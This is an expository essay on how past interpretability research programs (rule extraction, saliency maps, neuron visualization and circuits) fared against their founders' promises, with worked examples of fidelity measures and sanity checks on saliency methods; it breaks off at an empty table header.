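# How past interpretability research agendas fared against their initial promises

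## Four research programs and what they promised

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to make neural networks understandable to people. Since about 1990, researchers have pursued it in successive programs, each with its own methods and its own view of how they would be useful. Four programs are now old enough to judge: rule extraction, saliency maps, neuron visualization and the early study of circuits. Judging them fairly requires starting with what their founders wrote, and some founders promised much less than one might expect.

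### What there is to explain

A neural network is a very long calculation carried out by units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable *weight*, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. (A common choice outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.) The result is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs the answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show.

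A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It feeds the network examples with known answers, measures how far off each output is, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. People therefore "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

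Towell and Shavlik's 1991 paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives an example of a single neuron that can be read as a simple rule. The neuron has seven inputs, each either on or off. Three have weights of about 6.1 and the other four about 1.1, and the neuron switches on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 10.9. Any two of the heavy inputs are enough, since they total 12.2, but one heavy input plus all four light ones comes to only 10.5. The light inputs therefore never matter, and the neuron is on whenever at least two of the three heavy inputs are on.

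This kind of reading quickly stops working as networks grow. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its last two layers have 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, so the connections between them hold about four million weights. Anyone with the file can print all of these weights, but a single weight need not mean anything a person could put into words, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Each of the four programs proposed something to study other than individual weights.

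### Rule extraction, from about 1990

Researchers in rule extraction searched for a set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, that gives the same answers as a trained network. This simpler model, called a *surrogate*, stands in for the network. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s, defines the task as using a network and its training data to produce a description that people can comprehend and that "classifies instances in the same way as the network".

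Towell and Shavlik argued for extracting rules from trained networks. They wrote that finding out why a trained network makes a particular decision was "all but impossible", which made it hard to be confident in the network's reliability on a real problem or to apply what it had learned to related problems. They worked on problems from molecular biology, such as recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, in strands 57 bases long. They turned biologists' existing rules into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted a new set of rules from it. They reduced a network of 3,000 links to about a page of rules, which they admitted was "somewhat murky".

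Training had led the network to disregard a large part of the biologists' starting rules, and other methods of refining rules had dropped the same ones. Towell and Shavlik concluded that this demonstrated that machine learning "can provide valuable evidence about biological theories". They also said plainly that the method worked only on networks built from rules in this way, and that networks of arbitrary design violated its assumptions.

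Setiono and Liu (1995) were bolder in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, arguing that extracted rules explain a network's predictions and that "thereby, the network can be understood". Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, more modestly called rules a "promising perspective" on the problem. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) opened the field's standard survey, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, by warning that without some capacity for explanation the "full potential" of trained networks might go unrealized. They were describing a need, and left open whether extracted rules would meet it. Founders of later programs wrote similar statements, which are easy to misremember as promises.

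### Saliency maps, from about 2013

By 2013 neural networks had become the best available method for recognizing objects in photographs, and they were far too large to summarize in a page of rules. A saliency map explains less than such rules would, scoring only how much each pixel in one image mattered to one answer. Simonyan and colleagues measured this by calculating how much the network's score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The method is fast because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

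They promised only that the maps would show where in a picture the object is, although nobody had marked any object's position in the training data. They wrote nothing about trust or safety. They tested this in the object-location part of ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, and their system got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winner, which had learned from marked positions, got 29.9% wrong. Their own entry from the year before had also learned from marked positions, and it got 50.0% wrong. An error rate of 46.4% was respectable for a by-product of a network trained only on labels, so the founders kept their promise within the founding paper.

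Zeiler and Fergus had somewhat larger hopes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), they covered up parts of an image to see which parts the network's answer depended on, and reconstructed the patterns that excite units inside it. They wrote that without a clear understanding of how such networks work, developing better ones "is reduced to trial-and-error". They implied that engineers could find a network's faults by inspecting it.

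In August 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, called for proposals under the title *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016). The goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue and test operators deciding when an autonomous vehicle is fit for a mission. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (DARPA, 2016), the agency specified that these users would be experts in the subject at hand and not in machine learning.

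DARPA also committed to measuring results, which sets its call apart from most founding texts. Over four years, an evaluator would test whether explanations improved people's performance on real tasks, compared with existing systems that had a basic interface. The agency ranked the capabilities it wanted from easiest to hardest: explaining a single decision, conveying a model's overall strengths and weaknesses, and letting users identify and correct its mistakes. It warned that most techniques of the day might not allow such correction.

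The call covered much more than saliency maps. It invited simpler models that are readable from the start, and methods that treat a network as a black box and fit an approximate explanation to its inputs and outputs. It described existing pictures of what networks detect, including the reconstructions by Zeiler and Fergus, as "several small steps towards explainability". The most demanding promise associated with saliency maps therefore came from a funder, nearly three years after the method, and described what the funder hoped to buy. It seems fair to hold the researchers who joined the program to that promise, but not the 2013 papers.

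### Neuron visualization, 2009 to 2018

Saliency maps explain a network's answer for a single image, but in parallel, researchers also studied what a given part of the network responds to in general. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues introduced the core method, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase a chosen neuron's activation. The resulting image is called a *feature visualization*. Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but has no recognizable content, so much of the research went into constraints that keep the image natural, such as shifting and rotating it slightly at every step.

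The program's best-known statement is *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. Google Research's 2017 announcement, which has the same title, used pictures to describe a network that detects edges in its early layers, then textures and patterns, and later parts of objects. Google's follow-up, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), combined the pictures with information about how the detected features affected the network's output. A reader could see both that a network had detected a floppy ear and how much the ear raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

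Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert conceded that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", but they saw it as a building block that, "combined with additional tools, will empower humans to understand these systems". They made this prediction firmly without naming the tools, and it is hard to say what result would have counted against it. They also acknowledged a difficulty that later grew. One neuron in their network responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network, and said they had "almost no clue" how to choose better ones.

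### Early circuits, 2020 to 2022

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI extended the study of single neurons to the connections between them. They first established what individual neurons respond to, then read the weights between them to see how one neuron is built from others. For instance, a car neuron has strong positive weights from window neurons at the top of its receptive field and from wheel neurons at the bottom. A *circuit* is a connected group of neurons, like this one, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

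The essay claims that networks consist of understandable *features* (properties of the input, such as a curve, that a network represents internally), that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and modeled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which, they noted, "turned out to be horribly wrong". They offered only "anecdotal" evidence that circuits recur across networks. But they also wrote that once one knows the features, "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", which is a firm claim, at least for the handful of circuits they had studied. They proposed testing it by checking whether someone who understands a circuit can predict what happens when its weights are edited.

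*Zoom In* offers modest practical payoffs. The clearest is new knowledge, which the paper presents as a hope that "some researchers have". Its candidate is a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, a useful sign of an object's edge that nobody on the team had expected. The paper also suggests that circuits could "perhaps" become a foundation for statements about a whole model's behavior. One obstacle was *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, like the one that responds to both cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight has to represent 25 different connections. *Zoom In* proposes that networks may overlap features to store more of them than they have neurons, a hypothesis it calls *superposition*, and expresses the hope that somebody will find a way to separate them.

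Safety became an explicit aim in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, as quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. "If this were possible", they wrote, it "could potentially" give a more systematic way to explain known safety problems and identify new ones, and "perhaps even" to anticipate those of models not yet built. Given these qualifications, the sentence expresses a hope, and it would be a misreading to count it as a broken promise.

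### Five kinds of payoff

A *promised payoff* is a practical benefit that a program's own authors said their work would bring. The founding texts contain five kinds. *Justified trust* means that users rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Finding errors* means discovering specific faults. *New knowledge* means that people learn something about the world, such as a fact about DNA, from what a network has learned. *Assurance* is a warranted belief that a system is safe. It requires more than finding errors, since a tool may reveal ten faults without giving any reason to think there isn't an eleventh. *Control* means that people can change what a system does in the way they intend.

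| Payoff | Strongest founding statement | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | DARPA: expert users will "appropriately trust" AI systems | Program goal, with tests scheduled |
| Finding errors | DARPA: explanations "would greatly help" analysts to weed out false alarms | Firm |
| New knowledge | Towell and Shavlik: extracted rules give evidence about biological theories | Firm, presented as already shown |
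| Assurance | Elhage and colleagues: reverse engineering might anticipate the safety problems of future models | Hope, heavily hedged |
| Control | DARPA: users might correct a system's mistakes | Hope, flagged as perhaps out of reach |

Two of the programs fit the table badly. Simonyan and colleagues promised to locate objects, which is none of the five payoffs. The founders of neuron visualization promised understanding but said little about its use. The firm promises are also mostly about payoffs that researchers can check within a few years, while the promise of assurance, the payoff with the most at stake, is the most cautiously worded. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues built their survey around the still open question of whether understanding a model's workings makes it safer.

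### Fidelity and faithfulness

All five payoffs depend on whether an explanation is true of the network, which can mean two things. *Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's, and it is easy to measure by running both on the same inputs and counting the agreements. *Faithfulness* is whether an explanation reflects the computation that the network performs. It is harder to measure, and a surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful.

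Suppose a bank trains a network to approve loans. Of 100 past applicants, 50 have high incomes and live in the north of the city, 46 have low incomes and live in the south, and 4 have low incomes and live in the north. The network uses only the address and approves the 54 people in the north. A surrogate fitted to the network is the rule "approve if income is high", which approves 50. The two agree on 96 of the 100 applicants, a fidelity of 96%, but the rule is wrong about which input the network uses. A refused applicant from the south who raises their income and reapplies from the same address will be refused again.

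DARPA came close to inviting this problem when its list of approaches included methods that use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible explanation can fit every recorded decision and still be false.

How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. Someone who wants new knowledge about DNA may not care whether the rules copy the network, as long as they are right about DNA. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) similarly separated fidelity from accuracy, meaning how well the rules hold on new cases, and argued that extracting rules *using* a network is a different job from extracting them *for* a network. For users who meet only familiar cases, high fidelity may be enough to tell them what the network will do. Assurance is more demanding because it concerns untried situations, where a surrogate's past agreement with the network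 is weak evidence.

A surrogate used to control a network must be faithful to how the network computes, even if their outputs always agree. Suppose a small network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It has one neuron for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and it subtracts the second activation from the first. A surrogate might instead check whether "the left is on and the right is off, or the right is on and the left is off". The two give the same answer for all four settings of the switches. But an engineer who wants the network to stop reporting the left switch won't find a neuron that detects "left on, right off".

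## How faithfully extracted rules copied their networks

Researchers in rule extraction were measuring fidelity by the early 1990s, and their rules and trees usually gave the same answer as the network in about nine cases out of ten. The remaining tenth matters more than its size suggests because it includes many of the cases the network got wrong.

They got their rules in two ways: by reading the network's weights, or by ignoring the weights and learning from the network's answers.

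### Reading rules off the weights

The best-known method that works from the weights is M-of-N, which produces rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe it in full in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The method assumes that every neuron is almost fully on or off, so that it can stand for a yes-or-no statement, and that training does not change what a neuron means. The second assumption is plausible mainly because Towell and Shavlik built the initial network from biologists' rules, with a neuron for each term.

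Take a neuron with five strong inputs, A to E, whose weights are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, and four weak inputs with weights of 0.3. It switches on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 5. The method has six steps:

1. Group similar weights, merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves the five strong inputs in one group and the four weak ones in another.
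2. Replace each weight with its group's average, here 2.0 and 0.3.
3. Drop the groups that don't matter. A group goes if it can never change whether the neuron switches on, or if removing it makes no difference on any training example.
4. Fix the weights and retrain the thresholds, to make up for the changes so far.
5. Write what is left as a rule. If the weak group has gone and the threshold is still 5, the neuron is on when 2.0 times the number of strong inputs that are on exceeds 5.
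6. Simplify the arithmetic away where possible: the neuron is on when at least 3 of A, B, C, D and E are on.

Ordinary if-then rules need ten lines to express the condition "any three of A, B, C, D and E", one for each combination (ABC, ABD and so on). For a neuron that needs any 10 of 20 inputs, they need 184,756 lines.

In this example, the rule and the original neuron disagree when two strong inputs and all four weak ones are on. Those inputs add up to 5.2, which switches the neuron on, but the 3-of-5 rule gives "off". Step 3 still discards the weak inputs if no training example has that combination. Towell and Shavlik attributed most of the disagreements between rules and networks to weak connections that add up in this way.

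They tested the method on two DNA tasks. In the first, the network had to recognize promoters among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The second used 1,000 sequences of 60 bases each and concerned splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. The network had to decide whether the middle of each sequence was one of the two kinds of junction or neither.

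A rival method that searched for ordinary if-then rules produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik printed nine M-of-N rules for promoters, several of which were still weighted sums. On promoters, the M-of-N rules classified new sequences about as well as the networks did, and significantly better than every other rule-learning method in the comparison. On splice junctions, they did no better than the baseline, C4.5, a simpler, standard program that learns a decision tree directly from the data. C4.5 also matched the networks on that task.

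Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules agreed with their networks on 93% of splice-junction examples and 99% of promoter examples, but these were the same examples that had trained the networks. When the network was right, the rules agreed with it 95% of the time on splice junctions and 98% on promoters. When it was wrong, they agreed with it only 31% and 10% of the time. Those last two percentages probably rest on few cases, since networks make few mistakes on their own training examples, but the gap is very wide. The promoter figures are also slightly inconsistent, perhaps because of rounding, since the overall 99% can't be higher than both 98% and 10%.

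### Better rules can be worse copies

On the promoter task, the extracted rules disagreed with the network on about nine in ten of its mistakes. Because the task has only two possible answers, each of these disagreements corrected a mistake. Towell and Shavlik's explanation was that extraction removes weak connections, which often fit quirks of the training examples.

They found support for this in an artificial task, where the correct rules are known and the examples are cartoon figures described by six features such as head shape and jacket color. They gave networks a corrupted version of the correct rules and counted how many training examples it took to recover. In all but one of the versions they plotted, the extracted rules classified every figure correctly after fewer examples than the network itself needed, so for part of training the rules were more accurate than the network they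 were supposed to describe.

This suits a biologist but not an engineer who reads the rules to find the network's faults, because the rules leave out many of those faults. Zhou later named this conflict the "fidelity-accuracy dilemma". Evidence that a method delivers one promised benefit, new knowledge, can therefore count against another, finding errors, and a single score for "rule quality" doesn't show which of the two the method serves.

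### Learning from the network's answers

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik proposed treating the network as an *oracle*, a source that answers any question put to it, and learning rules from its answers instead of searching through possible rules. They developed this approach into TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

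TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers, so the tree learns to copy the network, mistakes included. It then looks for the yes-or-no test that best separates inputs the network classifies differently. It tries to improve that test by extending it into an M-of-N condition. Each outcome of the test leads to a new branch, where the process repeats.

An ordinary tree-learning program has less data to work with after each split. After five even splits of 468 sequences, each branch has only about 15. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that meet the conditions leading to the branch, drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, and runs the network on them. In the first experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test.

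It also chooses which branch to grow next by multiplying the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05, so it is expanded first. Growth stops when nearly all the inputs in each branch have the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

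Craven ran the largest evaluation of the period in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). He measured fidelity on examples that neither the network nor TREPAN had seen, a stricter test than Towell and Shavlik's. He chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary decision trees, since otherwise there is little reason to extract a tree from a network. The figures below are averages over repeated runs.

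| Task | Weights and thresholds in network | Network correct | Extracted tree correct | C4.5 tree correct | Fidelity | Conditions in extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 267 | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words | 2,342 | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 2,277 | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 |
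| Telephone faults (20 networks combined) | 10,839 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 |
| Party of members of Congress | 673 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 29.7 |

In every row, the tree TREPAN extracted from the network was more accurate than the C4.5 tree trained on the data, though the difference was not statistically significant on promoters and Congress. So the networks contained something useful that TREPAN could extract.

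For the four tasks with two possible answers, we can calculate from the table how many of the networks' mistakes the trees copied, because two models then disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.6%, and they disagreed on 10.9%. Both were therefore wrong on half of (9.4 + 12.6 − 10.9)%, or about 5.6% of cases, which is roughly 60% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives just under 60% for protein-coding DNA, 85% for Congress and 91% for heart disease. The heart-disease tree was a good guide to its network's errors, but the two DNA trees missed about four in ten, even though the protein-coding tree had a fidelity of 94.1%.

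### Which disagreements matter

Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building, deciding whether a car should stop or continue. An extracted tree with four tests made the same choice as the network 89% to 92% of the time. TREPAN had learned only from periods when all passengers were traveling down, but the tree matched the network no less often when some were traveling up. This is mild evidence that the tree matches the network outside the conditions it was extracted from. When the tree and network disagreed, the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were usually about equal.

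The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. Fidelity was only about 80%, and tests added to the tree after the first barely improved it. But simulated trading on the tree's predictions earned nearly the same profit over time as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation was that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, and the tree matched the large ones better than the small ones. A fidelity score counts every disagreement equally, so it can understate or overstate how good a surrogate is.

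Fidelity also depends on the choice of inputs. On the telephone task, it rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Craven stopped TREPAN from making up inputs. Several features of a telephone fault depend on each other, and TREPAN's invented cases broke many of these dependencies, so the tree was learning how the networks behave on faults that would rarely or never happen.

### Small networks, named inputs and no readers

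These were good results for the networks of the time, but the conditions were favorable. The largest single networks in the table had a few thousand parameters, while the photograph classifier that Simonyan and colleagues studied had millions.

The inputs were also things people already understood, such as a patient's type of chest pain, a vote on aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, or the base at a given position in a strand of DNA. TREPAN needs only a network's outputs, so in principle it can be run on a network of any size. But it builds its trees from conditions on the inputs, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a condition on the brightness of one pixel in a photograph.

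Neither Towell and Shavlik nor Craven tested whether people could understand the extracted rules, and both judged comprehensibility by size instead. Towell and Shavlik counted rules and conditions and judged the M-of-N sets small enough for experts to follow, though they were "not completely satisfied" with how readable the rules were. Craven used the size of a tree, citing psychological findings that people prefer simple concepts.

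One of Craven's trees shows that this is a weak stand-in. His sample tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests, which makes it one of the smallest in the thesis. The first test is whether at least 11 of 13 statements about three-letter DNA sequences are true, and the second is whether at least 14 of 28 further statements are true. There are about 40 million ways to choose 14 statements out of 28. A person could apply this tree by hand, but they probably wouldn't learn from it what makes DNA code for a protein.

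Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* pointed out that rules can always copy a network perfectly if it has finitely many possible inputs, since in the worst case one can write a rule for each input. A short set of rules is harder to find. With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 3ⁿ possible if-then rules for a given answer, because a rule can require each feature to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion possible rules. Researchers have since proved that some versions of the search are computationally hard.

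Other methods of the 1990s made different compromises. Setiono and Liu simplified the network before extracting rules, by penalizing large weights during training and then pruning connections, so their method could not be applied to an existing network unchanged. Thrun's *validity intervals* pass ranges of activations, rather than single values, through the layers to check that a rule holds for every input it covers. A successful check guarantees the rule, whereas TREPAN relies on sampled inputs, but Craven warned that such checks might succeed only for very narrow rules.

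Craven designed TREPAN on the conjecture that, for many tasks, no concise description copies the network perfectly. He called the fidelity in some tasks "disappointing". For promoters, he suggested this was because the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions, which a small tree can't express. I think this is the most informative remark in the early literature, because it attributes the problem to the networks rather than the extraction algorithm. If a network really does use many weak clues at once, a better algorithm will not make the explanation short.

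### What came later

In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik, two of the field's leaders, wrote that rule extraction had not had the impact it should have after nearly ten years of active research. They thought it still could if researchers turned to "several commonly overlooked issues". Craven's thesis had already listed three weaknesses of TREPAN: it could not describe numerical predictions, it sometimes found no tree that was both concise and faithful, and it came with no strong guarantee of how much computing a given level of fidelity would take.

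Lending suited rule extraction better than most fields, because the inputs have names and a refused applicant may want a reason. In 2003, Bart Baesens and colleagues extracted rules from networks trained on three real credit datasets and turned them into tables that a credit manager could consult. In *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, Martens, Huysmans and colleagues applied rule extraction to another type of classifier that is hard to read, also for credit scoring.

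Deep networks were harder to copy with rules. DeepRED, which Jan Ruben Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, describes each layer with rules about the layer before it, then merges the rules until they refer only to the inputs. It extends older methods that work from the weights and, like them, tends to produce very long rule sets.

Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton used a network as an oracle in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), working with images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A tree trained on the correct labels reached 94.45%, and one trained on the network's answers reached 96.76%. As with TREPAN, learning from the network helped, but the better tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network. Each test in the tree was a weighted sum over all the pixels, so the tree lacked the short, named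 conditions that made the trees of the 1990s attractive.

The oracle approach did better with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a set of numbers from each step to the next. The surrogate for these networks is usually a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as each item arrives. Jacobsson (2005) reviewed and classified this work in *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*.

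In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from trained networks by querying each network and searching for sequences on which it and the automaton disagreed. Each disagreement meant either that the automaton needed refining or that the network had learned the wrong rule. They found that some networks with perfect test scores, including one trained to recognize simple email addresses, still accepted plainly invalid sequences. Searching for individual disagreements, instead of measuring average agreement, exposed these errors. The researchers could recognize the mistakes because they were working with small artificial languages and knew the correct rules.

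## Control tests on saliency maps

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph the way one can know the rules of a small artificial language. Fidelity can't be used to judge a map either, because a map doesn't predict outputs to compare with the network's. Researchers at first mostly judged maps by how convincing they looked, but from 2017 some began to test the methods themselves. They mainly used *control tests*, which check that a method gives a different result when there is nothing to explain, as in a network that has learned nothing.

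### How the methods work

The *plain gradient*, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the network's score for one class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. It is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's brightness changes. *Gradient times input* multiplies this rate by xᵢ.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass that calculates the gradient. At each neuron, it sets negative values to zero, which removes the contribution of any neuron that lowers the score at that point in the calculation. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than those made from plain gradients.

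*Integrated gradients* compares the input with a reference input x′, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies by how far the pixel has moved:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to the difference between the scores for x and x′, a property called *completeness*.

*Grad-CAM* works on the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each show where in the image one learned pattern appears. It averages the gradient of S over each grid Aᵏ to get a weight wₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result, max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ), is a coarse, smooth patch. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that patch by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

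Two other popular methods don't need the gradient. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages the feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added.

A fire alarm with two sensors illustrates how plain gradients and integrated gradients differ. The alarm level is min(1, 2s + h), where s is the smoke reading and h the heat reading, and both readings are 1. The alarm is already at its maximum, so a small change in either reading has no effect, and the plain gradient is (0, 0), as if neither smoke nor heat mattered. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference point, here (0, 0), to the actual readings. At the point (α, α) on this line, the level is min(1, 3α), so the gradient is (2, 1) until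 α reaches 1/3 and (0, 0) after that. The average is (2/3, 1/3). The method multiplies this by each reading's change from the reference, which is 1 for both, so the attributions are 2/3 for smoke and 1/3 for heat. They add up to the full rise in the alarm level.

The attributions depend on the reference point. If it is (1, 0), where smoke alone already raises the alarm's output to its maximum, the output is constant along the line to (1, 1), so both attributions are zero.

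Guided backpropagation can fail even when the alarm is below its maximum. A network can compute the same function in the form 1 − max(0, 1 − 2s − h), with one neuron whose output lowers the alarm level. At s = h = 0.2 the plain gradient is (2, 1), but guided backpropagation discards the negative gradient passed back to that neuron and gives (0, 0).

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

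Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and checked whether the saliency maps changed. Their main experiment used Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input until no trained weights remained. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothes.

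They compared the maps before and after with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one between the pixel scores and one between their absolute values. The other two were SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two images, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of their edges.

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized, which Adebayo and colleagues counted as a pass. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. Results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, and the unsigned correlation with the original map stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which meant that whether the highlighted pixels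 counted for or against "bird" had become arbitrary.

Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those from guided backpropagation, a method that failed the test.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them to over 95% training accuracy. The networks could only memorize these labels, so they did no better than guessing on new images. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and the digit remained easy to see in the integrated gradients maps, although the signs of the attributions had changed. An analyst could easily have mistaken the maps from these last two methods for maps of a working network.

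Part of the reason is that black pixels have the value zero, so multiplying any gradient, even a random one, by an image of a white digit on a black background gives a picture of the digit. Convolution also contributes. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. In a uniform area the same pattern of neurons is active everywhere and the map is flat, but at an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up even if the filter's weights are random. A standard edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

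### Deleting pixels and shifting inputs

A saliency map can depend on the network and still pick out the wrong pixels. One check is to replace the pixels a method ranks highest with gray and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But a photograph altered this way is unlike anything the network trained on, so accuracy may fall no matter which pixels are replaced.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% when they deleted 90% of the pixels at random. A new network trained on images degraded the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information had survived but the original network couldn't use it.

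They therefore proposed *remove and retrain*. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average color, then trained five new networks from scratch. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking on all three image datasets and at every level of deletion. These three methods were also no better than an edge detector.

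SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, also failed to beat the random ranking. Two variants, which average the squared maps or take their variance, beat it by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues could not explain this, but noticed that these two variants seemed to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels.

Later work suggests that *remove and retrain* favors smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to small photographs. Grad-CAM scored well, but removing pixels in the order ranked by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The paper's own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, but about the same after some blur was added to its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)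 also reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps.

A more basic limitation, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained network is not the one the map describes. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, the original network may use only one of them. Deleting that group doesn't make the new network less accurate, because it can learn to use the other. A map can therefore score poorly even if it describes the original network correctly.

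In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) ran the opposite test, making a change that should not affect the map. They took a digit classifier whose input pixels ranged from 0 to 1 and built a copy for pixels ranging from −1 to 0, adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same answer for every digit. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input produced different ones.

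The fire alarm example shows why. At s = h = 0.2, gradient times input gives (0.4, 0.2). If both sensors report 1 less and the alarm corrects for it, both readings become −0.8 and the attributions become (−1.6, −0.8). The alarm level hasn't changed, but smoke and heat now seem to lower it.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the reference was a black image and failed when it was an image of zeros. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because zero means black in one network and white in the other, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. But Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. The checkerboard then appeared in the map with either reference, although the network's outputs had not changed.

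| Method | Random weights | Remove and retrain | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
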